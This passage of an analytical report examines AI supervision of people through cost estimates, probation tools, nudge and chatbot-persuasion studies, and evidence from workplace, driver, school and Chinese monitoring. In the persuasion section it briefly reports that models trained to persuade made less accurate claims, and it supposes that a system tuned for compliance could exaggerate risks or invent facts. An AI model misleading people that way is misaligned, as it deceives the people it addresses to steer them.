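Bostrom writes that if his system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. At $1.33 to the pound, $140 is about £105, so covering 50 million adults would cost £5.3 billion a year. Tagging them would cost 46 times as much.

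The $140 is a hypothetical price, though, and Bostrom gives no breakdown. It would have to cover the whole system for one person for a year, including the device, data transmission, AI, monitoring stations staffed around the clock, and the inspectors, police units and drones that they send out. That comes to 2.4 cents an hour, assuming 16 waking hours a day. The 1 percent figure depends on how world output is measured. For the 2019 population, the total is nearly $1.1 trillion, which was about 0.8 percent of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, but 1.2 percent at market exchange rates.

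AI supervision through people's own phones would avoid several costs of tagging. Nobody would have to fit, charge for or collect a device, and software could do the routine checks and write the first draft of each file. But hardware is already a small part of the cost of tagging. The government has set aside up to £105 million for the extra tagging under the Sentencing Act, and only £21 million is for buying tags.

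Investigations, home visits, hearings and appeals would remain, and their cost depends mainly on how often the system is wrong. The table shows a rough calculation using the £27 hourly cost from above. The other inputs are invented.

| Cost per person per year | One false alarm per 100 days | One false alarm per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute review of every false alarm | £8.20 | 8p |
| Two-hour investigation of one in ten | £19.70 | 20p |
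| £500 appeal for one in 50 | £36.50 | 36p |
| **Total** | **£64.40** | **64p** |
| **Total for 50 million adults** | **£3.2 billion** | **£32 million** |

At the higher error rate, dealing with innocent people would use up more than 60 percent of the £105, leaving less than 40 percent for sensing and catching offenders. People would also file 3.65 million appeals a year, more than twice the number of criminal cases that reach magistrates' courts in England and Wales. An institution could save most of this money by refusing to hear appeals, so there is good reason to be suspicious of a cheap system.

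Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, if it "works as advertised". England and Wales spend roughly £20 billion a year on policing, so £5.3 billion could be recovered if crime fell far enough. The tagging studies give little reason to expect such a fall in serious crime. The system would also detect many offenses that now go unnoticed, which would cost the police and courts money unless they ignored them.

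By this calculation, a rich country could still afford mass AI supervision, though it could never have afforded mass tagging. An employer or insurer could pay even less by leaving investigations to the police and appeals to those who could afford a lawyer.

### How probation services use AI now

Probation services have so far used AI more to help staff than to watch offenders. The most widely used tool in England and Wales is Justice Transcribe, which records, transcribes and summarizes meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, over 12,000 officers have it, and it summarized more than 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026.

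The National Audit Office's case study *Productivity improvement* (October 2026) puts the potential saving at 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. That equals about 280 full-time staff, which is useful but much less than the shortage. The figure is also uncertain. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) uses a "broad operational assumption" of ten minutes saved per meeting, and says this ignores differences in meeting length or summary quality.

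People on probation can also check in online. They report how they are and what help they need, and record a video that software compares with a photo on file. Staff then confirm the match. In London, Norfolk and North Kent, the service is piloting a chatbot called Fred, which answers questions about appointments, unpaid work and license conditions. It makes no decisions about anyone's sentence. The ministry says early feedback has been very positive, but no trial has yet tested whether Fred reduces breaches.

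Other tools, such as the crime-matching software described earlier, are closer to surveillance. Staff check that software's matches before the police get them. Prisons have used an algorithm since 2019 to estimate how many violent incidents each prisoner is likely to be involved in over the next year. In the United States, correctional agencies routinely use software to estimate the risk of reoffending, guide release decisions and decide how closely to supervise people, according to *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (Savage, Nava and colleagues, 2026).

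Savage and colleagues, one of whom had spent over 25 years in California's prisons, also asked 31 formerly incarcerated people what tools they would want. They used a paper survey with ten open questions so that people could take their time over a painful subject. The survey was mainly about preparing for a parole hearing, at which a board decides whether to release someone early.

The respondents wanted help dealing with the institution. Some had struggled with the psychological terms the board expected them to use, and wanted a tool to explain them in familiar language. Others wanted a way to document the courses and good works they had completed in prison, because board members judged them by stereotypes. The board thought people manipulative if they didn't speak as a "rehabilitated" person should, and unreformed if they fitted the stereotype of a prisoner. Respondents also wanted to reduce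 the work their families do to help them meet parole conditions.

A sample of 31 can't show what most former prisoners want, and preparing for a hearing is different from living under supervision. But the requests fit the difficulty tag wearers have in learning how much leeway they have and proving where they were. An AI tool that explained the limits and kept evidence for the wearer could help with both problems, using the same data a supervisor would use to detect violations. Fred can explain the formal conditions but not the unwritten leeway.

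The Government Office for Science roundtable found good evidence that apps and chatbots which encourage responsibility or help with addiction add value when they support the relationship between a probation officer and an offender rather than replace it. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands use technology sparingly, to support trained professionals. The roundtable summary combines participants' views and isn't a new review of the evidence, but it matches the Australian program in which wearers met their officers often. An AI supervisor for 50 million people would have no such officers to support.

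### A text message or a tag?

Court attendance is the best outcome for comparing prompting with monitoring, because researchers have tested both. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a low-level offense. Redesigning the summons form to make the date and place easier to find cut missed appearances by 13 percent. In a separate randomized trial, text reminders cut them by 21 percent.

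Defendants in Cook County faced more serious charges, so a second trial makes a better comparison. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2025), Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a public defender's office in California to receive text reminders or not. Judges issued warrants over missed court dates for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them. The share jailed for missed dates was 6.6 percent without reminders and 5.2 percent with them.

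Rivera's estimates for Chicago imply that about 12 percent of comparable defendants missed court without a tag and under 7 percent with one. The rate without a tag is almost the same as the starting rate in the text-message study. Text messages reduced missed court dates by 2.4 percentage points, a little under half the 5.5-point reduction from a tag and house arrest. This comparison is rough because the studies measured missed dates differently and took place in different courts.

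The difference in cost is much larger. At $15 a day, a tag worn for 100 days costs $1,500, or about $27,000 for each defendant it keeps from missing court ($1,500 ÷ 0.055). Even if all the reminders for one client cost $1, the figure would be about $42 ($1 ÷ 0.024). A court would need a strong additional reason to use the tag. It might have one for a defendant who intends to flee, because reminders are meant for people who might forget the date.

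### How much do nudges change?

Court reminders are among the most successful nudges, but researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who received a nudge would do better than about 67 percent of people who didn't.

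Maier and colleagues replied the same year with *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals, so an average of published studies is too high. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a range that reached zero. With an effect of that size, the average person who received a nudge would do better than only about 52 percent of people who did not. Because the results varied widely, they accepted that some nudges might work.

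DellaVigna and Linos avoided most of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8 percent. The average increase in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. Selective publication explained about 70 percent of the gap.

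The nudge units' figure is the best guide to the results a government would get, since it includes the failures. It suggests that nudges usually work, but only slightly. The figure comes mostly from letters and emails about single actions, such as paying a bill or signing up for a program, which are much easier than giving up a habit. Even if prompts cut offending by the same 8 percent, in a group where 0.5 percent would otherwise offend, a government would have to supervise 2,500 people to keep one from offending (1 ÷ (0.005 × 0.08)).

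### Are chatbots more persuasive?

Unlike a letter that is the same for everyone, AI can answer objections and adapt what it says to the person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with another person or with GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

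Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from personal information in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Personalization added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, increased persuasion far more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

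The second study deserves more weight on personalization because it was so much larger. But neither study gave the AI nearly as much information as a supervisor would have, which could include a person's messages, movements and sleep. Both also tested older models than those in use now. And both measured opinions after one conversation, but a man who agrees with a chatbot that he should stay sober may still drink that evening.

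People who read a reminder that comes every few months may dismiss reminders unread if they get ten a day, and single experiments can't detect this. The finding on accuracy is also worrying, because an institution that trains its system to get compliance could end up with one that exaggerates the risks or invents what the neighbors are doing. People who noticed would have good reason to ignore it afterwards.

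### When does a prompt become a threat?

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein, who popularized the term, write that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Whether a prompt from an AI supervisor meets that condition depends on what happens to the record.

Suppose an app detects a man with a drinking problem walking towards a pub and suggests that he call a friend. He loses nothing by ignoring the message if it disappears when he dismisses it. But if the app stores "ignored 14 prompts" and a court, landlord or employer can see this, each prompt makes him worse off unless he obeys. In the notation of Johnson and colleagues, a plain suggestion doesn't change χ, the person's characteristics, but a recorded dismissal becomes part of it.

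The prompt is meant to help him, but it can even make his position worse. If he says that he lost track of time or didn't realize where he was, an official can point out that the system warned him at 18:40 and use the warning as evidence that he acted deliberately.

This happens when a record exists, someone with power over the person could obtain it, and the person knows or suspects this, even if nobody intends to punish him. In San Francisco, officials quickly found new uses for stored location data, and people who wear tags worry about penalties that officials rarely impose. Even Fred's users might reasonably want to know who can read their conversations before they mention a missed appointment or a relapse.

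The threat of a penalty might also improve the results. Most people deterred by a possible penalty would not be deterred by a suggestion alone, so an institution whose nudges worked poorly would be tempted to let officials see who ignored them. People would then comply more on the points the system checks, but those who most needed help would probably be less honest, because admitting a problem would create a record of it.

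### What AI changes in the forecast

AI supervision would probably reduce more kinds of minor misconduct than tagging does, because it can detect more of them and remind people before they break a rule. It should help most where people forget or misunderstand a rule, and text messages could achieve much of that improvement without any monitoring. Prompts without consequences would probably change the behavior of a few people in a hundred, and fewer where the conduct is a habit or brings in money. There is no good evidence yet that AI persuasion would do much better over months or years.

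Better interpretation should make an AI's alerts about simple rules more accurate than a tag's, because the system can check an innocent explanation against a record. It should help less with threats, intentions and moods, which even people disagree about. The prediction for serious crime therefore stays the same.

The biggest change with AI is that supervision costs less. Tagging is too expensive to use on people who are unlikely to offend, which has limited its spread even where the law has not. AI would largely remove that limit, especially for institutions that skip investigations and appeals. Supervision could then spread to groups for whom it does almost no good, because even a tiny benefit would seem worth the price.

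## What has the monitoring of ordinary people shown so far?

Cheap monitoring already covers millions of people who have committed no offense. Employers record calls and keystrokes, insurers track how customers brake, and schools scan what pupils write. Few of these systems collect as much information as a full AI supervisor would. But most of the people they cover would otherwise not be monitored, which is rarely true of the people in tagging studies.

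### Employees

Research on tagging suggests that monitoring should reduce the minor misconduct it can detect, but workplace research gives little support for this as a general rule. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of employees and laboratory volunteers. The table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

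| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Rule-breaking and similar conduct | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The harms are small. With a correlation of 0.11, about 54 percent of monitored people would have above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of an equally large unmonitored group. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough review since then, covering 94 samples and over 23,000 people. It also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more open and less invasive, but monitoring still raised their stress.

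The result on rule-breaking is the least certain, because it rests on 11 samples and on employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers. It may arise because employers install monitoring where staff already misbehave, or because staff resent the monitoring and work less in return. Closer detection probably explains much of the rise in new cases among tagged defendants in Chicago, but it can't explain this result, because the figures don't come from the monitoring systems.

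The most worrying finding for AI supervision is that monitoring was more strongly linked to stress and lower job satisfaction when the system told people how they were doing. In studies with this feedback, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10. Other differences between the studies could explain part of the gap. But an AI supervisor that nudges people gives them feedback all day, so the averages in the table may understate its effect on them.

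Monitoring has worked better when it concerned one specific thing. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag likely theft by serving staff. Theft fell by 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior. In call centers, *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found that call quality was better when monitored assessments were closer together. An experiment cited by Siegel and colleagues found that airline captains saved more fuel when they had a specific target.

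Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand washing in hospitals because it is a "single, well-defined behavior", unlike a whole job. That makes it a good test of narrow monitoring. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed 71 hospital units where badges recorded whether staff cleaned their hands. Compliance rose sharply, then slowly declined. In units that stopped monitoring, it fell below its level before the badges were introduced. Tagging studies had suggested that the benefit would fade, but not that people might end up doing worse than if they had never been monitored. One explanation is that staff had come to see hand washing as something they did because they were monitored.

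Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, before employers had much AI. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek asked people to think up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI monitored them. Partway through, both groups got the same message to come up with more ideas. Those who thought it came from an AI produced fewer ideas and complained more. In another of their experiments, people minded AI monitoring less when its stated purpose was to help them improve. These were short tasks with strangers, so they can't show whether employees would get used to an AI over months.

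Newer evidence from real workplaces comes mostly from surveys. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at over 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. Most thought the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, such as not knowing who was accountable for a mistake. In the Dutch survey described earlier, employees monitored by devices felt slightly less recognized at work, which suggests that the burden on employees is usually mild.

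Workplace research therefore supports the prediction about minor misconduct only where the conduct is narrow and easy to check. Monitoring a whole job has not made people behave better on average. The research is also consistent with the prediction that monitoring without severe penalties causes mild distress, but it can't test how monitoring would affect serious crime.

### Drivers

Car insurance provides the best evidence that ordinary people behave better while a machine is monitoring them. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) used records of more than a million customers of an American insurer. New customers could choose to plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and it could beep when they did something that counted against them. Customers who took part got a small discount, and safe drivers got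 a further discount on later premiums. The average later discount was about 7 percent, although bad driving could raise the price.

The insurer had no records from before customers joined, so the study compared claims during monitoring with claims afterwards. It used the same difference-in-differences method as the Swedish tagging research, with drivers who never had a device as the comparison group. Claims among monitored drivers rose relative to that group after the device was removed. After adjusting for days when the device was not in use, Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers were about 30 percent safer while monitored. The results show that much of the improvement was temporary, but the method can't detect lasting improvement, because a driver who learned to brake gently and kept doing so would have the same record in both periods.

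The device prevented 0.009 liability claims per driver in the first six months, so the insurer had to monitor about 110 drivers to prevent one claim (1 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 111). That is far fewer than the earlier estimate of 1,000 people monitored to keep one from offending, mainly because accidents are more common than the offenses in that example.

This result also complicates the prediction that monitoring will do little about serious harm. Car crashes are serious, but many result from speeding and other minor habits that a driver can easily change for six months. Monitoring may therefore prevent serious harm that results from carelessness, but it would have less effect on a planned assault.

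The drivers were volunteers, and only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the program. More than a quarter of those who enrolled dropped out, nearly all of them during a two-month grace period when they could leave without penalty. Jin and Vasserman think the people who stayed out may have been less able to change how they drove, so the effect on all drivers would probably be smaller than 30 percent. They also can't tell how much of the effect came from the discount and how much from being watched.

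Compulsory monitoring of American truck drivers had worse results. Since December 2017, most long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic device that logs their driving hours, because paper logs were easy to falsify. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents did not fall. At small companies, inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding. Drivers who could no longer work extra hours seem to have driven faster to finish on time. Any AI supervisor whose customer judges it by one number also risks improving that number without achieving the rule's purpose.

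Carmakers, meanwhile, were collecting similar data from drivers who had not knowingly agreed to it. *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers' Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* (Hill, 2024) described a man near Seattle whose car insurance premium had risen by 21 percent. The file he requested from the data broker LexisNexis detailed 640 trips in his Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) car. GM's Smart Driver feature recorded driving behavior, such as hard braking, as often as every three seconds, according to Location Business News' *FTC Bans General Motors from Selling Driver Data for Five Years*.

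In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against GM and its subsidiary OnStar. The FTC had accused them of using a misleading process to enroll drivers and of selling drivers' data without consent. The order bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with some exceptions such as emergencies. A trade group objected that the ban would hurt competition in insurance based on driving data. The FTC replied that GM had misled drivers about who would use their data and for what.

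Drivers didn't know they were being monitored, so the monitoring couldn't make them drive more safely. It gave insurers information without giving drivers anything in return. The case supports the prediction that companies will reuse monitoring data for new purposes, and that people may not find out for years. It also shows that a regulator can stop the reuse, at least for a time, although here the companies had already sold data from millions of vehicles.

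### Pupils

School monitoring comes closest to AI supervision as defined here, because AI interprets what pupils write and the consequences can be severe. One supplier, Gaggle, scans the accounts of about 6 million American pupils in roughly 1,500 districts, according to Fortune (2025). It looks for signs of suicide, violence, bullying and similar problems. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve companies said they monitored pupils around the clock, and ten said they used AI to flag activity. Only six mentioned a team of people who reviewed the flags.

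The best count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. For the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained the school district's records through a public-records request. Gaggle, the district's monitoring software, had alerted staff to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Staff judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them, but the pupils' backup copies showed that the pictures contained none.

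Lawrence has around 10,000 pupils. If the software covered all of them every day, about 800 false alarms in ten months works out at

800 ÷ (10,000 × 300) ≈ 2.7 per 10,000 person-days.

That rate is much closer to the optimistic rate used earlier (one per 10,000) than to the pessimistic one (one per 100). Still, only about a third of Gaggle's alerts were right, even though it looks for many fairly common problems. In the earlier example of 50 million adults who commit 500 serious offenses a day, the same rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms a day, and only about 3 percent of alerts would be right.

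The system also eventually affects more pupils than the daily rate suggests. In an investigation with the Seattle Times, Bryan and Lurye found that Gaggle alerts had flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, within a year, about 10 percent of the district. At one arts school the share was about one in four. Some of these alerts were useful. A counselor at Skyview High, another school in the district, said the alerts gave her a reason to meet pupils she did not know.

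What happened after an alert depended on local rules. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A 13-year-old girl there, whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents' lawsuit says officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

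In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of these examinations may have saved a child's life, and others may have traumatized a child who was in no danger. Nobody has published follow-up data showing how many were in each group.

Suppliers make much stronger claims. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) says the company helped save 1,088 pupils' lives in the 2024–25 school year. This is hard to believe, because around 3,000 Americans under 20 die by suicide each year, so we would expect roughly 300 to 400 such deaths among Gaggle's 6 million pupils. If Gaggle had prevented 1,088 deaths, its pupils would have to have been several times more likely than other young people to die by suicide without it. The company is probably counting emergencies in which somebody intervened, most of which would not have ended in death.

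*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* measured suicide rates rather than alerts. Beacon is a competing product that alerts schools to pupils at risk. The study compared 65 counties that used it steadily with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjusting for population and region.

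This effect on suicide may not be real, though one so large would justify many false alarms. Beacon covers only pupils whose schools have bought it. If it covered half of a county's young people, it would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4 percent. Districts that buy such software may also have hired more counselors. According to the study itself, causal inferences are limited, and the footnote describing the analysis in GoGuardian (2025) begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in it. An independent trial that gave the software to randomly chosen districts could show whether it prevents suicides. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring reduces suicide or violence.

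Pupils seem to hold back when they know they are monitored. In *Online and Observed* (2021), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 58 percent of pupils at monitored schools agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. A pupil who stops writing about suicide on a school laptop may be harder to help, so monitoring could hide some of the cases it is meant to find.

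The Lawrence district stopped using Gaggle while pupils were suing it over the surveillance, and asked a judge to dismiss the case partly for that reason. It did not tell the court that it had switched to a similar product from ManagedMethods, as Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. When pupils asked for records about the switch, the district failed to produce them, and a federal judge ruled in 2026 that it had broken the state's open-records law (Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*). The judge later ordered the district to pay the pupils about $113,000 in legal fees and costs.

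The district changed supplier in time for a new school year, which counts against the earlier prediction that customers would find it hard to leave an AI supplier. The monitoring itself, however, proved hard to end. Evidence from school monitoring supports the predictions about false alarms, people giving up lawful conduct, and suppliers reporting activity instead of results. It can't yet show whether monitoring prevents rare tragedies.

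### Whole populations

China has no national score for citizens, although its social credit system is the usual example of a government that scores everyone's behavior. Since publishing a plan for the system in 2014, the government has mainly built records of whether companies follow regulations, along with blacklists of people and firms that have broken particular rules. Yang's *China just announced a new social credit law* (2022), in MIT Technology Review, explains that foreign reports wrongly described a few local experiments as a national program.

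The best known of these scoring systems was in Rongcheng, a city of about half a million. Every resident started with 1,000 points. Under a 2016 rule that the city has since overhauled, a resident lost 50 points for spreading "harmful information" online and gained 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition. One person lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly posting letters about a medical dispute. Such systems have had little effect on most people's lives, and no province has adopted one.

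The courts' blacklist has more serious consequences. It names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually to pay a debt, and it held about 8.5 million names in late 2023. People on it can't buy plane tickets or travel on most high-speed trains. By the end of 2018, authorities had blocked more than 17 million attempted plane ticket purchases. But courts add people to the list after a court case, without relying on sensors or AI, so the people on it are more like offenders than like the general public.

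Social credit therefore provides little evidence about whether AI supervision would change behavior, but it does provide evidence about mission creep. Local governments added conduct such as jaywalking to their schemes, and in December 2020 the central government told them to use blacklists only where laws or national rules allowed it. The schemes expanded easily, as tagging did, but a stronger authority could reverse some of the expansion.

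Surveys have found China's social credit system popular. *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) reports that 80 percent of 2,209 internet users surveyed approved of it. Some may have been afraid to say otherwise, and many knew only its benefits. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) found that telling Chinese students the government could use the system for repression lowered their support. People's approval of a system before they understand its penalties is therefore a poor guide to how they would feel under it.

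A system much closer to AI supervision has operated in Xinjiang, a region of western China where most people belong to Muslim minorities. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), by Human Rights Watch, examined the app that police there used to enter data and receive instructions. A central program collected data from sources such as checkpoints, phones and electricity meters, and flagged people for investigation. It treated behavior such as using too much electricity or seldom socializing with neighbors as suspicious.

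The *China Cables*, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include figures for one week in June 2017. The program flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious that week. Authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to detention camps that the government called training centers, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. In England and Wales, by contrast, officials are known to act on only a few percent of tag alerts. The software helped officials in Xinjiang choose whom to detain, but it did not cause the mass detention, which the government wanted. Human review of alerts does not protect people if the reviewers have orders to fill camps.

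Ordinary security cameras provide better evidence of how watching a whole population affects crime. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. This supports the prediction from tagging that monitoring reduces minor or opportunistic offenses much more than serious ones.

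### Do people give up lawful conduct?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they are, or may be, watched. Researchers can rarely observe this directly. But in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The surveillance had been going on for years, but people learned about it suddenly, so researchers could compare their behavior before and after the revelations.

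*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". Traffic fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, although reading these articles was legal. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker) compared 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. Searches fell by only a few percent for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

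These effects were limited to topics that seemed risky. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found that people hardly changed their other habits to protect their privacy. The Wikipedia result may also partly reflect changes in the news, since people look up terrorism more after an attack.

Stronger surveillance with harsher penalties seems to do more damage. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had a dense network of informers, with more in some regions than others for administrative reasons. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used these differences to estimate the effect of spying. Even after reunification, people in more heavily spied-on counties trusted others and public institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed. Software might not have the same effect on trust, because the Stasi's informers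 were neighbors and colleagues, which gave people good reason to distrust each other.

Evidence on AI again comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of protests with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and more purchases were followed by less unrest. The study doesn't show how many people stayed at home out of fear and how many the police stopped.

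Together, these studies support the forecast, based on people who wear tags, that people keep well inside limits they can't see. They also suggest that the effect is small when nobody expects a penalty and large when the penalty is severe. In the American studies, people knew about the surveillance but faced almost no chance of consequences for what they read. An AI supervisor that reported people to their employer would probably affect more of what they read and write than the Snowden revelations did.

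### What do the successful cases share?

Monitoring succeeded most clearly when it measured something narrow that people could control, such as how gently drivers braked, whether waiters stole, or how often nurses washed their hands. Better numbers then usually meant better behavior. The truck drivers' hours were just as easy to measure, but the truckers could obey the limit and still drive dangerously, so a narrow measure is not enough if people can compensate by behaving worse in ways it doesn't cover.

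It is harder to credit the improvements to consent, a time limit or a reward, because only the insurance program clearly combined all three. The restaurants improved without giving staff a choice, an end date or a direct reward, although honest waiters may have earned more in tips. Consent may therefore affect how people feel about monitoring more than whether they change their behavior. Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers minded monitoring less, so a voluntary program mostly attracts people who will not suffer much from it, while a compulsory one would also include everyone who had good reason to refuse.

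Paying everyone to agree to monitoring would be expensive. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, or about £70. Paying 50 million adults that much for every six months of monitoring would cost £7 billion a year, more than the £5.3 billion that Bostrom's entire system would cost at his hypothetical price. The insurer's device only recorded driving, and people would presumably want more to let an AI read their messages. Many would still refuse a payment set at the average, because they dislike monitoring more than the average person does.

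So AI supervision will probably work best as a voluntary program that watches one habit for a few months and pays people for improving. It could reduce real harm, including accidents, for as long as it runs. A compulsory system that watches everything should do worse on average than these examples, because it would include people who can't or won't change, and much of what it measured would be only loosely related to the harm it was meant to prevent.

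## What rules does the tagging record support?

People under compulsory supervision can't unplug a device that becomes a nuisance, as a driver who volunteers for monitoring can, so they depend on rules that restrain whoever runs the supervision. The tagging record supports eight such rules, each a response to a problem that has already occurred.

| Rule | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An official authorizes monitoring for each person individually | San Francisco tagged many people who would probably have been free anyway |
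| The authorization states a purpose | Singapore's police used data that ministers had said was only for contact tracing |
| Monitoring ends on a set date unless a proper review renews it | A Chicago defense lawyer described reviews that took about 30 seconds |
| The operator tests its response to alerts before adding people | England and Wales roughly doubled tagging without learning how many breaches led to action |
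| The operator publishes error rates and outcomes | Officials could not say how many people they were failing to monitor |
| People can explain themselves before a penalty | A man in Cook County spent five years in prison after taking a shower in his sister's apartment |
| Nobody reuses the data without new authority | San Francisco's sheriff gave location trails to any police force that asked |
| A public body controls the supplier's data | The British government paid to monitor people who had died or gone back to prison |

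### Five reforms in Illinois

Illinois has tried several of these rules. Its Pretrial Fairness Act of 2021 changed how courts could monitor adults awaiting trial, starting that July, though it is best known for abolishing cash bail in September 2023. Segal, Leito and colleagues (2025) examined the results in Cook County in *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, written for Chicago Appleseed, which campaigns against mass incarceration. They analyzed official records and interviewed nine former wearers, four defense lawyers, and four advocates and service providers.

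| What the law now requires | Result in Cook County |
|---|---|
| A judge may order a tag only if nothing less restrictive would protect an identifiable person or bring the defendant to court | The number of people on tags fell after September 2023 but was back to its old level by late 2024 |
| Judges must review each order every 60 days | No visible effect on how long people stay on tags |
| Wearers can go out on at least two days a week for basic needs | Shopping and medical visits became easier, but permission to work remained unreliable |
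| Prosecutors can charge a wearer with escape only if he meant to evade prosecution | Felony escape charges fell from over 500 in 2020 to just over 100 in 2023 |
| Time on a restrictive tag counts towards a later prison sentence | More people get credit, though some judges shortened curfews to avoid giving it |

The stricter test for escape was the clearest success. Escape charges fell by about 80 percent, and the number of people on tags fell much less, so fewer people being tagged can't explain a drop that large. Before the reform, a felony escape charge could bring two to five years in prison on top of any other sentence, and prosecutors would offer to drop it in return for a guilty plea. The man who took the shower had left his own apartment but not the building. A court acquitted him of the original drug charges but sentenced him to ten years for escape. He had served five by the time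 an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2023.

The 60-day reviews failed. If judges had been using them to release people, the records would show a cluster of releases around the sixtieth day, but they don't. Defense lawyers thought judges feared being blamed if someone they released committed a crime. The law also protected people on the tag by giving them credit towards a sentence, but this gave lawyers a reason not to ask for a review, because a client who came off the tag would stop earning credit.

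Guaranteed movement helped most in the county sheriff's program, which usually kept people at home all day. One wearer had waited three months for permission to buy groceries. After the reform, parents could walk their children to school twice a week. But the sheriff's office could still refuse permission to work, and one man lost his job of two years when the office suddenly stopped approving his schedule.

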